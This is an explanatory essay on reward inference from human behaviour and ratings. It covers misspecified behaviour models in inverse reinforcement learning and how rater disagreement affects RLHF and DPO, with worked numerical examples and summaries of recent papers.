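The theorem also applies to groups of demonstrators. If a thousand people share a reward, then for any other reward there is a set of planners, one per person, that explains what they all do. To learn anything about the shared reward, the learner has to assume something about how people's planning differs.

Suppose the learner knows almost everything about the short-sighted reader. She is noisily rational with a temperature of 1, her reward is linear in the library and riding, and her goal has γ = 1/2. It doesn't know only how far ahead she looks. She rides from home 42 per cent of the time and stays in the library 84 per cent of the time, so her log-odds in favour of the library are −1/3 and 5/3. As before, the difference between them gives riding a weight of −1. Their average, 2/3, is the future benefit of being in the library as she sees it, which equals *a*γ/(1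 − γ) for a library weight of *a*. (Here the value of an action assumes that she plans to act optimally afterwards.)

If the learner assumes she plans with γ = 1/2, it concludes that *a* is 2/3 and that she should stay at home. If it knows she plans with γ = 1/4, it gets the correct weight of 2 and concludes that she should go. Ten thousand readers with the same short-sightedness would produce the same frequencies, so observing them would not settle whether she should stay or go.

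Now add a second reader with the same goal who plans with the correct γ of 1/2. She rides from home 62 per cent of the time, and for her the future benefit of the library is 1.5. Because she prefers to make the trip, this equals γ(*a* + 1). She has given the learner one more equation but also one more unknown, namely how far ahead she looks. Many library weights still fit both readers:

| Library weight | First reader's γ | Second reader's γ | Best plan from home |
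|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.79 | Stay |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Ride over and stay |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.30 | Ride over and stay |

Comparing the readers shows that the second looks further ahead, but not whether the first is too short-sighted or the second too patient. If the learner also knows that nobody plans with a γ above 1/2, the first reader's choices imply only that the library weight is at least 2/3, but the second reader's imply that it is at least 2. That is enough to conclude that the trip is worth making, which requires only a weight above 1.

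Averaging also cannot remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose each person misjudges a value by a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.5 plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of about 0.54 for 100 people, and still 0.5 for a billion. The spread between people reveals the size of the independent errors but gives no information about the shared one, which cannot be distinguished from a difference in what everybody wants. The same problem arose in a simpler form for teachers whose noise had an unknown distribution.

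A learner can detect a bias by comparing people if it knows that some factor should not affect their choices. For example, if it knows that social security numbers have no bearing on the value of chocolate, it can compare offers from buyers with high and low numbers and measure how much the numbers influence the offers. This still doesn't reveal what the chocolate would be worth to the buyers without the bias.

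### Which modelling errors are harmless

Most learners assume a behaviour model, a fixed rule for how rewards lead to policies, and rely on it being close enough to how the demonstrators behave. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) argues that no such model will ever be exactly right, because finding a complete one would mean answering many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology.

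In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in the assumed model of behavior do no harm when data are unlimited. They consider three models. In the first, people act optimally. In the second, called Boltzmann-rational, people choose noisily but favor actions that would be worth more if they acted optimally from the next step on, like the two readers above. The third, maximum causal entropy, adds the bonus for varied choices that Cao and colleagues use.

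| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

Assuming that demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational is much safer than assuming that they are optimal. Suppose that people slip at random in 10 per cent of decisions, and that a mistake loses 1 unit of reward in one decision and 3 in another. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with a temperature of 1 infers a loss of log 9, or about 2.2, in both. It finds the right action each time but misjudges how much each decision matters.

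The short-sighted reader breaks the condition in the table because her most common action at home is not the best one. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models guarantees a learned reward with exactly the right optimal policies if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong. But they presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a reward with similar optimal policies.

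### Small errors with large effects

This turned out to be false in the worst case. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for most unrelated pairs. To compute it, they first remove differences that don't affect the ranking, such as shaping and scale. A small distance guarantees a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

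Their Theorem 4 shows that a learner that assumes a wrong discount factor can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error. The theorem covers all three models in any environment where actions make a difference. For example, suppose a person's goal has a discount factor of 0.95 but she plans with 0.94. She can pay 945 now to receive 1,000 in the next period. This deal gains her 5 when discounted at 0.95, but it seems to her to lose 5 because she discounts at 0.94, so she usually declines. A learner that assumes she plans with 0.95 concludes that she is better off without the deal.

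The example works because two large rewards almost cancel. If the learner knows that rewards never cancel like this, it may be much safer. Skalse and Abate note that if only one transition has any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

It also matters whether her discounting is a mistake. If discounting at 0.94 were part of her goal, declining would be right, and a learner that declined on her behalf would serve her well despite its wrong assumption. That assumption would do harm only if the learner used the inferred reward elsewhere.

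Theorem 5 gives the same result for transition probabilities, and Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a slippery grid. A step to the right lands straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each with probability 1/3. One reward gives 1 for each outcome, while another gives −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so someone who knows the ground is slippery behaves the same under either. On firm ground, a step to the right always lands straight to the right, earning 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. A learner that wrongly assumes the ground is firm can therefore infer the opposite of what the person wants.

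A third result concerns small errors in the policy itself, which also arise when a learner estimates the policy from a sample. If a model is continuous, so that similar rewards lead to similar policies, then no limit on the error in the policy, however small, guarantees a distance below 1 (Theorem 3). For example, someone with a temperature of 1 takes the north road 50.25 per cent of the time if they find it better by 0.01, and 49.75 per cent of the time if they find it worse by 0.01, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred ranking. Choosing the wrong road loses only 0.01, however, so the resulting error is large only relative to what is at stake.

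Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping. The 2024 paper *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which shares its title with Skalse's thesis, extends this conclusion to all three main models.

These are all worst-case results, and one pair of rewards is enough to prove each of them. Skalse and Abate point out that a learner may still do well if the true reward probably belongs to a set that contains no such pairs.

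### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they first prove a negative result (Theorem 2). For any task with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and any set of demonstrations, there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the learner's squared error in the reward parameters exceeds half of its largest possible value. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

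Their main result (Theorem 3) excludes such people. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with a constant *c* that measures how sharply it curves. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

(2/*c*) × the average KL divergence between the person's true policy and the model's,

where KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Under this assumption, improving the model of the person steadily tightens the limit on the error in the reward.

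The bound is tighter when *c* is larger. For a noisily rational choice between two options with a temperature of 1, *c* is the smallest possible product of the two probabilities. If the options' values differ by at most 2, *c* is about 0.105, and a divergence of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.44. If they can differ by up to 5, the same divergence allows an error of up to 1.7, because the learner again sees too few mistakes to tell how serious they are.

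As stated, the assumption also has to hold in each state separately. It can't hold in a state with only two actions if the reward has more than one unknown parameter, because the frequency of one choice can't respond to every change in two or more parameters. An average over many states might satisfy it.

Skalse and Abate object that the concavity condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues assume the data determine a unique reward, which is seldom true. They also note that two sets of parameters can be close together yet give opposite rankings of policies. Hong and colleagues treat identifiability as a separate question. They concede that the condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem, but report that many natural biases satisfy it. In their experiments with gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, some of which used demonstrations from real people, small errors in the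 model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

Larger errors are more damaging. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming that a biased person was noisily rational greatly harmed the inference, for example when she was short-sighted. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but misjudged its strength did much better. For the short-sighted reader, for instance, any estimate of her planning γ below 0.4 gives a library weight above 1, so the learner makes the right decision even if its estimate is well off the true 0.25. It makes the wrong decision if it assumes that she has no bias.

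### Deciding what counts as a mistake

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and they do not conclude from the theorem that inferring goals is hopeless.

Some critics think the theorem shows little, because a few obvious assumptions would rule out the absurd explanations. One such assumption is that people's choices serve their goals better than random choices would. For the short-sighted reader, this rules out the anti-rational, indifferent and reversed explanations, but not the rational one, because no planner serves a reward better than a rational planner.

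Requiring a simple reward as well doesn't settle the question. A rational person with a weight of −1 for riding and 0 for the library would also stay wherever she was, and it is plausible that someone dislikes cycling and has no interest in the library. A learner that infers these preferences leaves her at home, while one that infers she is short-sighted takes her to the library. The critics are right that the most extreme alternatives are easy to dismiss, but choosing between the plausible ones is harder, and that choice determines what the learner does.

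A learner that considers only a short list of possible biases can do well. In work by Evans and colleagues that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, simulated people with different tastes walked through a town of vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut stores. Some were noisily rational, while others abandoned their plans when they were near a doughnut store, and only some of these foresaw the temptation. The learner inferred both preferences and biases with decent results. Armstrong and Mindermann find this unsurprising, because the learner considered only six kinds of planner and none of them was anti-rational. Even so, some of its conclusions were that either the person's choices were very noisy or she did not foresee temptation.

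When a demonstrator's choices are inconsistent, the learner can detect a mistake under weaker assumptions. Suppose a demonstrator swaps a novel for an atlas, swaps the atlas for a cookbook, and then pays £1 to swap the cookbook for the original novel. If she cares only about what she owns, at least one swap was a mistake, because she ends up with the same novel and £1 less. But the learner can't tell which swap was the mistake, and there may have been none if the demonstrator enjoys swapping.

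### Learning about the mistakes themselves

The learner could also study people's biases in tasks where it already knows the goal. Skalse credits Shah and colleagues (2019) with pioneering the use of machine learning to learn behaviour models from data. According to Mindermann and Armstrong, this work explored two assumptions. The learner either knows the rewards in some tasks and uses them to learn how the person plans, or it starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.

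Under the first approach, the learner might ask the reader to collect points and find that she prefers 1 point now to 3 in the next period, but 5 in the next period to 1 now. Her planning γ would therefore be between 1/5 and 1/3. Combined with her choices about the library, this would give a library weight between 1.3 and 2.7, so the learner would correctly conclude that the trip is worth making.

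This works only if she cares only about points in the first task and plans the same way in both. If she is patient with points but short-sighted about cycling, the learner will again infer a weight of 2/3 and leave her at home. The difference between chocolate and wine in the experiment with social security numbers suggests that a bias measured in one setting may not have the same strength in another. The second approach depends on the starting point, since the negated planner and reward would fit her choices just as well. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues found it difficult to learn biases without prior knowledge.

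Evidence about how people think could also help. The theorem treats the planner as a black box, but two planners that produce the same policy may reach it by different steps. If the reader describes her reasoning and never mentions the days after tomorrow, short-sightedness becomes more plausible than a dislike of cycling. Theories of how people use limited mental resources might also suggest which planners are likely. Mindermann and Armstrong object that such theories are extremely difficult to apply and assume human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

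A brain signal that grows stronger when the reader thinks about the library could represent her reward or its negative, depending on how the rest of her brain uses it. Asking her which it is provides useful data if the learner assumes people mostly report their wishes truthfully. However, people's reports of their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions, so the learner also needs a model of the mistakes people make when answering.

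## Human raters who disagree

Developers of language models learn what people want largely from raters, who judge answers instead of demonstrating good ones. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. From many such comparisons, the developer trains a reward model that scores answers. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

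1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. This is the noisily rational model with a temperature of 1. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It compares how likely the trained model and the original one are to give an answer, and uses a multiple of the logarithm of that ratio as the answer's score. Training adjusts the language model until these scores explain the comparisons as well as possible.

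Both methods pool all raters' comparisons and fit a single reward to them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) calls the assumption behind this preference homogeneity. When two raters choose differently between the same two answers, a single reward can explain the difference only as noise.

### Whether raters share a goal

Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar assumption about their teachers. They defend it with Rawls's analogy between grammar and moral rules, both of which people share but follow imperfectly. They say that research in moral psychology has confirmed the theory. If it also holds for raters, much of their disagreement should come from mistakes they would correct on a second look.

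Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes, often finding more than one for the same pair. These were some of the commonest:

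| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement among raters comes from individual taste, not mistakes. This is good evidence against treating raters as identical, but weaker evidence against Rawls, because people can share moral rules and still differ over how long an answer should be. Raters can also disagree when they share a goal. A physicist and a schoolchild want different explanations of Schrödinger's cat, although both want one that suits what they already know.

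The classification is also limited because the samples were small and the people who classified them agreed only moderately about the causes, which they inferred from the answers. A rater who picks the shorter of two answers may have a lasting preference for short answers or may have been in a hurry that day, and someone would have to ask her again to find out.

### Two crowds that look the same

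Suppose that 60 per cent of raters favour answer A by 2, that 40 per cent favour answer B by 4, and that everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. A's supporters pick it 88.1 per cent of the time, and B's supporters pick A 1.8 per cent of the time. A therefore wins

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.536,

or 53.6 per cent of comparisons. But the average reward favours B by 0.4, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

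A uniform crowd, in which every rater favours A by 0.14, also picks A 53.6 per cent of the time. If each rater makes one anonymous comparison, the two crowds produce the same data however many people take part. Yet the average reward is higher for B in the divided crowd and for A in the uniform one.

Asking every rater twice distinguishes the two crowds. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this in general. If a rater picks A with probability *p* and her two answers are independent, she gives the same answer twice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². In the divided crowd, this is 79 per cent for A's supporters and 96 per cent for B's, or 86 per cent overall, compared with 50 per cent in the uniform crowd. Out of 50 raters, that is about 43 repeating their answer rather than about 25.

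In general, the gap between how often two raters disagree with each other and how often one rater disagrees with herself measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. Two different raters disagree 50 per cent of the time in both crowds. One rater disagrees with herself 14 per cent of the time in the divided crowd and 50 per cent of the time in the uniform one, so the gap is 36 percentage points in the divided crowd and zero in the uniform one.

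This works only if raters reconsider the question when asked again. If 72 per cent of the uniform crowd remembered their first answer and repeated it, the crowd as a whole would also match its earlier answers 86 per cent of the time. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, in which no rater remembers an earlier answer. A rater may also repeat a mistake, such as a false belief about the facts, so lasting disagreement doesn't prove that people want different things. If everyone shares the same mistake, it won't show up as disagreement.

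Some raters may also have no preference and pick at random, which forced choices don't reveal. An even split could mean that everyone answers noisily, that half the raters firmly prefer each answer, or that nobody has a preference. Asking each rater the same question twice identifies firm preferences, and letting raters decline to choose identifies those without a preference. The distinction matters because a developer might want to average out noise, offer different answers to people with different firm preferences, and ask for more detail where raters have no preference.

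Even so, asking twice does not determine which answer has the higher average reward. Suppose half of the raters favour A by 3.14 and the other half favour B by 2.06. A again wins 53.6 per cent of comparisons, and raters again repeat their answers 86 per cent of the time, but the average reward now favours A by 0.54. Asking everyone a third time would distinguish this crowd from the original divided one. However, for any fixed number of repetitions, there are crowds with opposite averages that would give the same answers at the same rates.

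### What pooled comparisons measure

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criteria she applies. They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a score from voting theory (Theorem 3.1). An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the answers it could face.

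This ranking matches the ranking by average reward if the hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to each answer (Theorem 3.2). Such noise is exchangeable, which is the condition that made the most popular dish in the six-feature canteen the best one. Without such a condition, no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data (Theorem 3.4).

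Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well-off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Poorer students rely on that information to see how they could afford college. The chatbot learns to leave out the grant, although mentioning it would give users more reward on average.

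Borda counts also depend on which answers the developer happens to show. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user:

| Answer | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When raters see X and Y equally often, DPO with unlimited data ranks Y first if Z makes up 2 per cent of the answers they see, and X first if Z makes up 4 per cent.

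A developer could notice that no single reward fits these comparisons. With a single reward, the log-odds of X over Z and of Z over Y would add up to the log-odds of X over Y. Here they are 0.30 and −0.08, which add up to 0.22, while the log-odds of X over Y are −0.01. But the developer couldn't tell from the mismatch which answer has the higher average reward, and a different kind of noise could also cause one.

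Shirali and colleagues tested how often the choice of answers matters on 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. They estimated rewards for different groups of respondents and calculated the Borda counts of the options. For 306 questions, the ranking could change if some options appeared more often than others, and for 136 of those the top option could change. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23 per cent of the probability from some options to others was enough to change the ranking. These figures depend on the choice model used to estimate the rewards, but they suggest that the effect isn't confined to contrived examples.

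Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average reward can be lost by training a model on pooled preferences. They measure the loss by distortion, a term from voting theory for the worst-case ratio of the best available average reward to the average reward of the chosen option. In the divided crowd, suppose that each rater's less preferred answer is worth 0 to her. A is then worth 1.2 on average and B is worth 1.6, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.33. If B's supporters favoured it by 30 instead of 4, B would be worth 12 and the ratio would be 10. But A would still win 52.8 per cent of comparisons, because B's supporters already choose B almost every time. The ratio can therefore grow without limit unless the strength of people's preferences is limited. *The Sign Estimator* similarly reports that the standard approach gives weak preferences too much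 influence and strong ones too little.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide spread signals hidden context. They tested the model on a dataset in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without giving it the criterion used for each comparison. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The new model did so for 13 per cent when it used a score near the bottom of each answer's distribution. With this scoring, its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

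The predicted spread still depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions. With only two answers, for example, the developer observes one percentage, which can't determine two averages and two spreads.

### What information about raters makes possible

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for everyone should aim for the average reward across user types, partly because raters' choices, like those of demonstrators, reveal only differences in reward.

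Suppose A's supporters get a reward of 2 from A and 0 from B, while B's supporters get 0 from A and 4 from B. The two answers tie under a rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off group. If we add 1 to both rewards of B's supporters, A is better under this rule. If we instead add 1 to both rewards of A's supporters, B is better. We could not tell from any comparison which of the three versions is right. B's average reward is 0.4 higher than A's in all three.

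Under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, possibly plus a constant, avoids this problem (Proposition 3.1). Shirali and colleagues think the natural choice is to weight every person equally. However, the proposition covers only rules that score an answer by the rewards people get from that answer. A group's regret is how much less reward it gets than it would from its favourite answer. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its regret, so a rule based on regret is also well defined.

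Anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine which answer has the higher average reward (Proposition 5.1), but a developer with a little information about raters can still improve on DPO. When DPO is used to maximize average reward, it treats the crowd's probability of choosing answer A as if it came from one rater with the average reward. The error in this approximation depends mainly on how much the difference in reward between the two answers varies across raters. Shirali and colleagues estimate this variance from pairs of comparisons by the same person and add a correction to DPO. The two comparisons can be about different prompts, because a model trained on many such pairs can predict how often one person would choose A twice.

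For the divided crowd, the corrected equation puts B ahead by about 1.4, which is the right direction but more than three times the true lead. It gives the same result for the crowd in which half of the raters favour A by 3.14, because the paired data are the same. A has the higher average in that crowd, so the correction puts the wrong option ahead.

An exact method exists if every type of user labels every comparison. It uses only the comparisons on which all types agree (Proposition 6.1). Consider a panel of five raters, three of whom favour A by 2 and two of whom favour B by 4. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's odds of choosing A are e raised to the power of her reward difference. If the panel is unanimous, the odds that it chose A are the product of the five raters' odds:

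e² × e² × e² × e^(−4) × e^(−4) = e^(−2).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by 5 gives −0.4, which is exactly the average difference in reward. But the method uses only unanimous comparisons, and this panel is unanimous in about one of every 540.

Shirali and colleagues prove that methods like DPO, which fit the language model directly to comparisons, cannot avoid this waste (Theorem 6.2). With more than three types of user, any such method that is consistent (finds the right policy with unlimited data) must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. The theorem assumes that the training objective depends on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to those answers.

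A developer can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type of rater and averaging the models' scores. In the example, B's lead would reach three standard errors with roughly 1,600 labels, compared with about 58,000 if only unanimous panels count. Separate models require more training and storage, and the developer has to know each rater's type.

Shirali and colleagues also tested the unanimous method on a language model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The model trained with this method agreed with the average reward in 71.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 67.4 per cent for ordinary DPO. For each pair of answers, they drew new labels until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't count the labels that a real developer would have to throw away.

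### Asking raters different questions

Asking raters a different question can supply some of the missing information. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) assume that each rater's reward is linear in known features, and ask when a learner can identify how the weights vary across raters. One comparison between two answers per rater is not enough. If half the raters have exactly the opposite weights to the other half, every comparison splits evenly, as it would if no rater cared about any of the features.

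A single choice among three answers can be enough to distinguish raters who disagree from raters who are indifferent. Suppose the answers score 1, 0 and −1 on some feature, and half of the raters give it a weight of 2 while the rest give it a weight of −2. The two extreme answers then get 44 per cent of the choices each and the middle one gets 12 per cent. Indifferent raters would choose each answer a third of the time. A theorem from econometrics extends this result to the full distribution of weights (Theorem 4.2) if the features vary enough, very large weights are rare enough, and people's weights are unrelated to the answers they see.

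The distribution can be hard to learn even when it is identifiable in theory. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. With three-way choices, their method predicted the preferences of each opposite personality with 58 per cent accuracy. With two-way comparisons, accuracy was 52 and 55 per cent. Models given each rater's personality reached 76 and 77 per cent.

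*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person is enough to find an answer with nearly the highest average reward, even if people disagree. This seems to contradict Shirali and colleagues, but the proof makes stronger assumptions. It assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that everyone's weight vector has the same length, and that the developer can find a pair of answers that differ in any chosen direction.

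The developer can then ask each person to compare two answers that differ along a random direction, and count that direction as positive if she prefers the answer further along it and negative if she doesn't. The average of these signed directions points along a person's weights when taken over all directions, and along the crowd's average weights when also taken over people. One comparison per person still can't show how much people's rewards vary. Two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights, and so does one comparison in which people also say whether their preference is strong.

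Giving everyone's weights the same length is an important assumption. B has the higher average reward in the divided crowd only because its supporters feel twice as strongly as A's. If the two answers differed in a single feature, equal lengths would mean that everyone felt equally strongly, and A would have the higher average reward because 60 per cent of people prefer it. Developers might learn something about strength of feeling from response times, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites several recent papers that use response times to estimate preferences.

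### What developers record

According to Ge and colleagues, developers typically collect comparisons without recording which rater made them. The two datasets in *Diverging Preferences* originally contained only combined labels for each pair of answers. The first release of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 also left out examples with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Nvidia, have since released the individual labels for both datasets.

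Individual labels show which pairs raters label differently, but five labels from five different people only measure the split more precisely. To distinguish lasting disagreement from noise, a developer also has to record which labels came from the same person.

Training on every label doesn't solve the problem by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer in a pair about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed, whether the models learned from majority votes or from all the individual labels. A model that predicted a distribution of scores was better at identifying the pairs that divided raters. It did 0.16 better than standard models on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

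### Averaging as an ethical choice

Even with complete information about its raters, a developer has to decide how to combine their preferences. In the divided crowd, common rules lead to different choices:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority | A |
| Maximise the average reward | B |
| Minimise the largest regret of either group | B two-thirds of the time, A one-third |

The case for averaging is that it counts everyone equally and accounts for how much each person has at stake. In the college example, it would keep the information about the Pell Grant, while a majority vote would remove it. Someone who was equally likely to be any of the users would also expect the most reward from the answer with the highest average.

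One objection is that averaging rewards requires a common unit. A person's reward can be inferred from her choices only relative to her temperature, so B's supporters may seem to favour it by 4 because they care more or because they answer more carefully. Suppose A's supporters really favour A by 8 but have a temperature of 4. Their choices would be the same, but the average reward would favour A by 3.2. A developer that averages rewards therefore has to judge whose preferences are stronger, and comparisons alone can't justify that judgement.

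Ge and colleagues point out that averaging can also produce very unequal results. They consider subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of people's rewards from the average. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret of any group.

Shirali and colleagues describe a case where these aims conflict. A third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium-length ones. Long and short summaries both have a higher average reward than medium ones, but DPO selects medium, which they criticise as promoting mediocrity. Some people would call medium a fair compromise, because if the model had to write every summary at the same length, the largest regret would be 3 for medium, compared with 4 for long or short.

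Giving more weight to stronger preferences also gives more influence to people with extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. A rater who wanted more influence could get it by always choosing B, which would look like an unlimited preference for B in the Bradley–Terry model. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, but it limits each person's influence.

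Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of how to combine rewards is a social and policy question, and that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They also advise against treating a trained model as representing what the population wants. The average depends on who the raters are, and in the college example most of them come from well-off families. The developer could correct for this by giving poorer students' answers more weight, but only if it had recorded which answers were theirs.
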